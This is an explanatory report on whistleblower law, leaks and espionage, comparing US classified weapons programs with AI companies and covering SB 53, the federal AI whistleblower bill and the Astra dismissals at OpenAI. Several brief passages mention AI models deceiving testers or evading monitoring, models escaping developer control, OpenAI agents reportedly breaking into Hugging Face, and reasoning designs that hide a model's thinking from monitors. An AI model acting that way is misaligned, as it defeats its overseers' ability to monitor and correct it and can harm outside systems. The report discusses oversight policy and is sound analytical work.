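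1. The engineer gives it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
2. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the engineer may contact the committees herself. She must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions on protecting the secrets.

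The third step failed in 2019. An intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees after the Justice Department advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. The committees received it weeks late, after Atkinson had told them it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

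Despite its name, the 1998 Act did not forbid retaliation. President Obama banned it in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which also barred agencies from using clearance decisions as punishment. Congress wrote similar rules into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors' staff in 2018. The rules protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law, mismanagement, an abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who loses the agency's review can ask for a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. But the panel can only recommend a remedy, and the employee cannot take the retaliation claim to court.

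Most people who design and build nuclear weapons work for Department of Energy contractors, and they have better access to the courts. A provision of the Energy Reorganization Act protects them when they report violations of nuclear safety law, and the department has its own rules for contractors. A 2013 statute protects employees of federal contractors generally, but it does not apply to work for the intelligence agencies. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites this statute as a model because it covers people whom the government does not employ directly.

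Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at the former plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, brought a whistleblower claim under the Energy Reorganization Act. In 2010 he warned that tanks in a planned treatment plant might not mix radioactive waste well enough to prevent dangerous build-ups of plutonium and hydrogen gas. His employer, a subcontractor, removed him from the project and later laid him off. A federal safety board investigated his complaint and criticised the plant's safety culture, and the Department of Energy halted work on parts of the plant in 2012 because of unsolved technical problems. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that a jury should hear his case, and the company settled for $4.1 million.

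Tamosaitis waited five years for that money. The government itself seldom punished contractors for retaliation. The Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the Department of Energy had issued only two violation notices for it in 20 years.

### Losing a clearance after a complaint

The CIA engineer's managers may not need to dismiss her if they can persuade the agency to revoke her clearance. Courts rarely intervene in such decisions because of a case involving Thomas Egan, who worked at a Navy base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because every job at the base required a clearance.

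In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court reasoned that the President, as commander in chief, controls access to secrets. It also described a clearance decision as a prediction about what someone might do, which an outside board lacks the expertise to review. In an ordinary dismissal, the employer must prove its case to the board, whereas a clearance official must resolve doubts against the employee. The Court let the board check only whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

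Egan was not a whistleblower, but in 2000 a federal appeals court applied the decision in his case to one. It held that the board could not examine whether an agency had suspended a clearance in retaliation, because that would require reviewing the agency's reasons. This goes further than the argument about expertise supports. Judges may be poor at predicting who will betray a secret, but they routinely decide whether an employer's stated reason is the real one.

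Under the rules that followed Obama's directive, an agency that finds it revoked a clearance in retaliation must try to restore the employee's position and may pay up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. But reviewers must give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat.

Thomas Drake's case shows how little official channels could protect a whistleblower before 2012. Drake, a senior executive at the NSA, believed that a surveillance program called Trailblazer was wasting money and that a cheaper alternative protected Americans' privacy better. He told his superiors and congressional investigators, and he helped the Defense Department's inspector general examine a 2002 complaint by three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member. The inspector general's 2004 report supported much of the complaint, and the NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 after spending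 more than $1 billion.

Drake had meanwhile begun talking to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*, though he maintained he gave her nothing classified. FBI agents searched his home in November 2007, and he lost his clearance and then his career. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes carrying up to 35 years in prison, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping defence information. They dropped all ten charges the next year, shortly before trial, after the judge ruled on how much classified evidence they would have to disclose. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and the judge sentenced him to probation and community service.

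Drake's contact with the reporter gave investigators a reason to suspect him that was unrelated to his official complaint. But John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped identify Drake to prosecutors and destroyed documents relevant to his defence. If Crane is right, using the official channel also exposed Drake to prosecution.

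### Reporting wrongdoing in a company

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and offences, often after a scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. An employee who faces retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, go to federal court if the department takes too long, and win reinstatement and back pay.

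The department at first read the law narrowly. Gitau and colleagues report that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covers the staff of a public company's contractors. Another part of the Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence.

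The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects when a person's information leads to penalties above $1 million. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue directly for double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and his company dismissed him before he told the SEC. The ruling followed the wording of the statute, but it gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before their employer has a chance to fix the problem.

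An employee may need to disclose a trade secret to show what is wrong. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that an AI company's testing procedures can qualify for protection, as can the fact that it has achieved a particular capability. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are immune from federal and state trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It does not cover a disclosure to a newspaper, or one about a danger that the employee knows to be legal.

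The immunity came too late for employees of Theranos, a private company that falsely claimed to run accurate medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz, an engineer whose grandfather sat on the board, complained to the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2014 and resigned after her deputy sent a scornful reply. He then spoke to a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Lawyers for Theranos confronted him at his grandfather's house, accused him of revealing trade secrets and pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence.

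The company's lawyers also threatened to sue Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory. She wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories in September 2015, and its inspectors found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. Cheung's letter succeeded because federal rules already set standards for blood tests and the agency had the power to close laboratories that did not meet them.

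### Dangers that break no law

If a researcher finds that a new AI model can deceive its testers, and the company plans to release it anyway, there may be no equivalent of the blood-test rules. Sarbanes-Oxley would help if the company was publicly traded and had lied to shareholders about the tests. If the company had told shareholders the truth, or had said nothing that securities law required it to correct, the researcher would probably have no federal protection.

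In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Daniel Kokotajlo helped organise. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), they complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Kokotajlo had put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The signatories asked companies to accept anonymous reports and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

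California responded to part of the complaint with Senate Bill 53, dated September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Under the provision reproduced by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract or retaliation to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain causes, such as a model that helps with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

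LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act protects all employees who report violations of it, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report catastrophic risks that break no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or property damage, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*.

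An engineer who improves training speed and notices the deception may therefore have no protection for reporting it. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's narrow definition of covered employees and its lack of proper remedies and a time limit for claims. Covered employees can sue, ask a judge for a quick order against retaliation, and recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

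The California Legislature also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These summaries make it harder for directors to claim later that they were not told.

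The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has fully applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work. They can report internally or to an authority, which normally has three months to respond. They can also go public if those channels fail or the danger is imminent. If they then suffer retaliation, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. National law sets the compensation and penalties.

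The EU whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but not reports of dangers in general. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. The directive does not change national rules on classified information. It is also uncertain how much it would help a researcher whose job and employer are in California.

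### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were right, and could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a responsible person in the company.

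An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. The researcher with the deceptive model would have to show that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. Because a reasonable belief is enough under the bill, the obstacle may be smaller than they fear, but courts would need years to settle what "appropriately" means.

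They also identify people and losses that the bill may miss. A tester at an outside evaluation organisation is neither an employee nor a contractor of the laboratory whose model he tests. Double back pay may leave out unvested equity, which can be worth more than salary. A foreign researcher could still fear losing a visa. The bill would not protect anyone who went public, even after every other channel had failed.

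Under the bill, employees would still have to show that their report was a contributing factor in their punishment, and even that can be difficult. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

Congress had not passed the bill by November 5, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was assigned to the Senate's health and labor committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Unless Congress passes the bill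 before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to lead the health and labor committee.

Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued that the bill could fulfil its potential only alongside meaningful AI laws, and opposed federal proposals to block state ones. One such proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced state rules on frontier safety. By November 2026, its Democratic co-author was revising it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In Utah, a bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI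 Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### Are private employees better protected?

Whether private employees or people who work with classified information are better placed to raise concerns depends on whether one compares their right to report, their protection from retaliation or the power of the official who receives the report. People often assume that private employees can raise concerns more safely.

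| Law | Who is covered | Dangers that break no law | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence whistleblower rules | Intelligence agencies' staff and contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Correction by the agency; no lawsuit |
| Federal contractor law | Most contractors' staff, outside intelligence work | Yes, if substantial and specific | Reinstatement and compensation, with access to court |
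| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of public companies and their contractors | No | Reinstatement and back pay |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report securities violations to the SEC | No | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| California SB 53 | Certain safety staff of frontier developers | Yes, if catastrophic | Lawsuit, court orders and lawyers' fees |
| EU directive and AI Act | Anyone with a work connection | Only if they also breach the Act or defeat its purpose | Varies by country; employer must justify its action |
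| Federal AI bill (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

A CIA engineer may report a serious danger whether or not it is illegal, and may show classified evidence of it to an inspector general. Outside California, an AI researcher in the United States usually has a comparable right only if the danger also involves a violation of the law.

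Private employees who suffer retaliation have an advantage over engineers in classified programs if a statute covers their report. They can take their case to a court independent of their employer and can win substantial compensation, while the engineers must rely on officials within the executive branch. But private employees whose reports fall outside the statutes may have no remedy, because most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason.

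The officials who hear classified complaints have broad authority to investigate, though they are not fully independent. An inspector general can demand documents, and the intelligence committees can hold closed hearings and press Congress to cut a program's funding. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

An AI researcher in California can report to an Attorney General who is independent of the company but has narrower powers. If a large developer has broken its own published safety rules, the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties. If the developer has followed its rules and the model is still dangerous, SB 53 may protect the researcher's job but gives the Attorney General no power to stop the release.

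## Leaks to the press and the public

Some insiders take secrets to a reporter or post them online because they distrust the official channels or have other motives. Governments and companies both suffer such leaks, but nobody can say which suffers more, because the available counts measure different things and all omit leaks that nobody noticed.

### Counting government leaks

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, recorded more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information by the end of the war. The total includes both careless remarks and serious breaches, so it is better evidence of how closely security officers watched for leaks than of how much an enemy could have learned.

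In 1943 the Office of Censorship, which relied on voluntary cooperation, asked editors not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and most newspapers complied. But in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story about a secret city in New Mexico under J. Robert Oppenheimer, including local rumours about what he was making. General Groves looked into having the writer drafted, but the man was too old.

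After Hiroshima, the government expected disclosures from journalists and tens of thousands of former workers. It published an official history, the Smyth Report, on August 11, 1945. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, one purpose was to reduce leaks by making clear what people could and could not discuss. An official report also let Groves withhold details that a leak might have revealed. The report still helped Soviet engineers, who used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

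An agency whose secrets appear in the press can refer the leak to the Justice Department. The department received 120 such referrals in 2017, 88 in 2018, 71 in 2019 and 55 in 2020. There may have been fewer leaks, or agencies may have become less willing to report them. Agencies had some reason to doubt that reporting was worthwhile, since the FBI investigated only 26 of the 183 referrals made between 2005 and 2009 and identified 14 suspects.

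Agencies also have little reason to refer leaks for investigation when the leaks suit them. The legal scholar David Pozen argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that officials often give reporters secrets to promote a policy or test the public's reaction, and that the government tolerates this because it is useful. If he is right, referrals omit a large share of the leaks by senior officials.

### From Manning to Haugen

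A yearly count of leaks also gives a leaked sentence the same weight as a leaked archive. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave about 750,000 documents, including some 250,000 diplomatic cables, to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. The Army identified her because a hacker she had confided in reported her. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence after she had served about seven.

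In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programs and then named himself as the source. The House intelligence committee said he had copied an estimated 1.5 million documents, and journalists published only a small fraction of them. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but he has lived in Russia ever since.

Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared hundreds of pages of secrets, many about the war in Ukraine, with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He had no political cause. His superiors had caught him reading intelligence he did not need for his job and told him to stop, but he kept his access. He posted secrets for over a year before the leak became public in April 2023. In November 2024, a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

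In the best-known corporate case, Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left in 2021. Some of it was about Instagram's effects on teenagers. She gave the documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and then identified herself on television. Facebook disputed her interpretation of the documents but did not sue her.

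All four had legitimate access to the systems they copied from, and none of their employers stopped the copying. Two identified themselves. A source who takes fewer documents and tells nobody is much harder to find.

### Leaks and accidents at AI companies

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within about a week someone had posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already had. In January 2024 an employee of one of the early customers of Mistral, a French AI company, put a copy of a Mistral model online. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, so neither case is much evidence of how well a laboratory guards weights it keeps on its own computers.

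Several exposures since then have been accidents. In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model where anyone could find it. Within days it accidentally published the source code of its Claude Code programming tool, which rivals could then read.

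### The missing denominator

To compare two organisations of different sizes, one would calculate a rate:

leak rate = detected leaks ÷ (people with access × years)

The 120 referrals in 2017 come to about 30 per million people with clearances, based on the 2015 total of roughly four million. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. If its workforce averaged 100,000 over two years, its 1,500 cases come to 7,500 per million people per year, or 250 times the 2017 rate. This ratio exaggerates any difference in how much the two groups leaked, because the project's officers counted gossip, while modern agencies refer only disclosures they think serious enough for prosecutors.

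Companies rarely publish counts of their leaks. Facebook had roughly 60,000 employees in 2021, so counting only Frances Haugen gives a rate of about 17 leakers per million employees. This looks better than the government's figure only because it leaves out every leak that did not become famous.

The number of people with access is also uncertain. Clearance counts overstate it because need-to-know rules limit what cleared people can see. In a company with few internal barriers, nearly every engineer may have access. Former employees told reporters that anyone who could open OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Even if such a company employed a thousandth as many people as the government clears, more people might know a given secret there than in a weapons program.

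Detecting leaks is the hardest part of comparing leak rates. Suppose an agency has ten leaks and detects eight, while a company of the same size has thirty and detects three. The company would report a lower rate even though it had three times as many leaks. A classified document carries markings that identify it when it turns up in public. But if an engineer explains a training method to a friend at a rival company, there may be no document, and neither of them has any reason to report it.

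A fair comparison of leaks under state classification and corporate trade secrecy would need similar secrets in both systems, the same rule for counting leaks, and an estimate of how many leaks went undetected. Nobody has published such a study.

### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The physicist David Robert Grimes approached the problem from the other end in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He asked how long a secret would last if many people knew it. He assumed that each person has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, and that people act independently. If N people know the secret, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is

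f = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−f × t)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. Snowden revealed PRISM, an NSA surveillance program, after about six years. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, lasted 25 years by Grimes's count. Faulty forensic work at the FBI's laboratory took about six years to emerge. Grimes estimated that 30,000 people might have known about PRISM, 6,700 about Tuskegee and 500 about the FBI laboratory. For each secret, he chose the value of p that gave a 50% chance of exposure by the time it happened. This was about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 in a million for the FBI laboratory.

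If 5,000 people at a company know a secret and each has a 4 in a million chance of exposing it in a given year (p), the chance that at least one of them does so that year (f) is 1 − 0.999996^5000, or about 2 percent. The chance of exposure over ten years (L) is 1 − e^(−0.198), or about 18 percent. With the value of p from the FBI laboratory case, L would be more than 99 percent. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which of the three cases one thinks the company resembles.

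All three of those secrets came out. The data can't include secrets that nobody has exposed, which makes p too high. On the other hand, 30,000 was roughly the NSA's entire workforce, and if far fewer people knew about PRISM, Grimes's p is too low. Even with perfect data, each case supplies only one event, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it.

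The assumptions are also doubtful. Insiders are not equally likely to talk, and they influence each other, since one person's disclosure may encourage or frighten others. Grimes studied conspiracies involving wrongdoing or mass surveillance, which give people a moral reason to speak. An engineer who thinks a training method is properly kept secret has no such reason, though a large salary offer from a rival might provide a different one.

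Grimes's model gives the Manhattan Project about a 69 percent chance of exposure within three years, assuming 125,000 people who each have a 4 in a million chance per year of leaking the secret. Yet the public learned about the bomb from the government. The most likely explanation is that most of the workers did not know what they were making. Limiting what each person knows reduces the number of people who can reveal the secret, and in the model, halving that number helps as much as halving each person's chance of leaking it.

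### The Astra leak inquiry at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating a suspected leak. They deny leaking anything to the press, and the company has published no evidence that any of them did.

All three wanted AI models to stay easy to monitor. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check those steps for signs of trouble. According to the fullest account of the dismissals, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August,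 Balesni and colleagues had written a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni said the company had authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for another reason. Korbak was on the OpenAI team working with METR, an outside evaluator that had hired Greenblatt to help examine how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Korbak said the two communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

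On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the technique "opaque recurrence". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. On September 9 Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that Astra was less auditable than earlier models. The disclosure may have cost OpenAI part of its lead, but it raised a safety question of public interest.

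Within weeks OpenAI told its staff it was investigating the leak. Security officers called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The officers found that some of the three had set messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1.

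The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, and they heard different reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Both he and Balesni said OpenAI's leaders had also cited the disappearing messages.

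Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem but did not say what was.

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated with board members and top executives about their contacts outside the company, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to tell staff clearly how they may deal with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to let outside auditors work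 inside the company.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They alleged a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the industry must keep its models monitorable and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

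Both accounts could be partly true. Investigators looking for one leak may find other breaches, and permission to discuss a proposal with someone may not cover every way of doing so. The dispute is harder to settle because the chats used disappearing messages, which destroyed the evidence of whether they were harmless. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for saying so little, as thezvi concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* despite his sympathy for the researchers. But OpenAI has publicly accused people of serious misconduct and won't describe it even in general terms, so outsiders have to take a great deal on trust. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

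The law probably gives the researchers little help. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who said California's whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety groups, but reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had acted properly.

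On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could dismiss them for it. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by November 13 and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

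Anyone counting leaks at AI companies would have to decide how to count this case. The Information's story may count as one leak, whoever its source was. OpenAI might add three more for the researchers' conduct, which the researchers would not count as leaks.

### What investigators can demand

OpenAI could ask to see its employees' phones without going to a judge. The FBI would normally need the employees' consent or a warrant to search them, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. The researchers could have refused, but they would have risked being fired. California generally forbids employers to demand employees' personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. This exception would probably cover a suspected leak.

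OpenAI had much less power over people outside its staff. It could not search Greenblatt's phone or demand the reporters' records without first going to court, and a lawsuit might not have helped. When Apple tried to find out who had leaked its plans for a music product to two websites, a California appeals court ruled in 2006 that Apple could not force the sites or their email provider to identify the sources.

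The FBI can go further by obtaining phone and email records from service providers. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped a policy that had mostly kept prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak cases. In January 2026 agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her devices while investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents. Intelligence agencies can also make their staff take polygraph tests, which federal law bars most private employers from requiring.

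The government also gives accused leakers more protection than a company does before punishing them, even when only a clearance is at stake. OpenAI could dismiss the three researchers without written reasons or a chance to reply. However, it could not imprison them or stop them from working for another AI company, whereas Teixeira faces years in prison and is unlikely to hold a clearance again.

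## Foreign espionage against weapons programs and companies

In espionage, someone covertly takes a secret for a foreign state or a rival. Unlike with a leak to a newspaper, the owner may not find out for years. The American government did not learn until 1949 that a physicist at Los Alamos had given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

### Three spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and German Communist, fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and told an exiled German Communist leader that he had information for the Soviets. Britain sent him to America in 1943, and he reached Los Alamos the next year.

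The simplest bomb design fires one piece of uranium into another. That method doesn't work with plutonium, so the laboratory had to surround a plutonium core with explosives that squeezed it evenly from all sides. Fuchs worked on the theory of this second method, called implosion. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. He also passed on data about separating uranium isotopes.

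Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, aged 19, and offered to help. According to KGB notes quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he argued that the Soviet Union should follow the bomb's progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. He too supplied the implosion design. A second source made it less likely that the design was an American trick, which mattered because Soviet scientists had reason to fear execution if their first test failed.

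David Greenglass, an Army machinist, spied at the request of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. He handed over sketches of moulds for the explosive charges and a sample of part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. He knew little physics, so his material was much cruder than Fuchs's and Hall's.

Spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project. Most acted out of political belief, but the KGB liked to pay them anyway, because a spy who had taken money faced a heavier penalty and was less likely to confess. Fuchs accepted some money and later said he had done so to prove his loyalty.

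### Why vetting and compartments failed

Fuchs should have been easy to catch. British security officers had reports of his Communist past but cleared him because the bomb project needed physicists. The Americans then accepted Britain's assurance without investigating him themselves. Many of the best scientists of the time sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was an ally, so stricter political vetting would have excluded some of them from the project.

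Compartmentalization limited what factory workers could give away, but it couldn't stop Fuchs from taking the implosion design, because he needed access to it for his work. Oppenheimer also let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss one another's problems because he thought this would speed up the project. Compartmentalization worked better against Greenglass, although even a machinist could see the parts he was making.

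The FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies but did not get along. General Groves later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on finding disloyal people. He had also worried that Congress would discover the bomb's cost and cut its funding. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that this concern with secrecy at home drew effort away from stopping Soviet spies.

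Excluding everyone who might have divided loyalties can backfire. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

### How Venona exposed them

Venona was an American project to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables. A Soviet clerk first used a codebook to turn a message into numbers, m. The clerk then added random numbers, k, from a page that only the sender and recipient had and were supposed to destroy after one use. Without that page, nobody could recover m from the encrypted message, c = m + k.

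In 1942, however, the Soviet printers produced thousands of duplicate pages. When clerks encrypted two messages with the same page, American codebreakers could subtract one from the other:

c₁ − c₂ = (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

The random numbers cancelled out, so the codebreakers could test which common phrases would produce the remaining difference and gradually reconstruct the codebook. They began in 1943 and could read parts of some messages by the end of 1946, though they never read most of the messages.

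The cables referred to Fuchs by the cover names "Rest" and "Charles". In 1949 investigators matched details in the cables to the background and movements of Fuchs, who was by then working at a British nuclear laboratory. An interrogator from MI5, the British security service, told him that the service was certain of his guilt, without revealing how it knew, and let him think he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and received 14 years in prison, the maximum for his offence. His courier, Harry Gold, led the FBI to Greenglass, who testified against his sister Ethel and her husband Julius Rosenberg. The United States executed the Rosenbergs in 1953.

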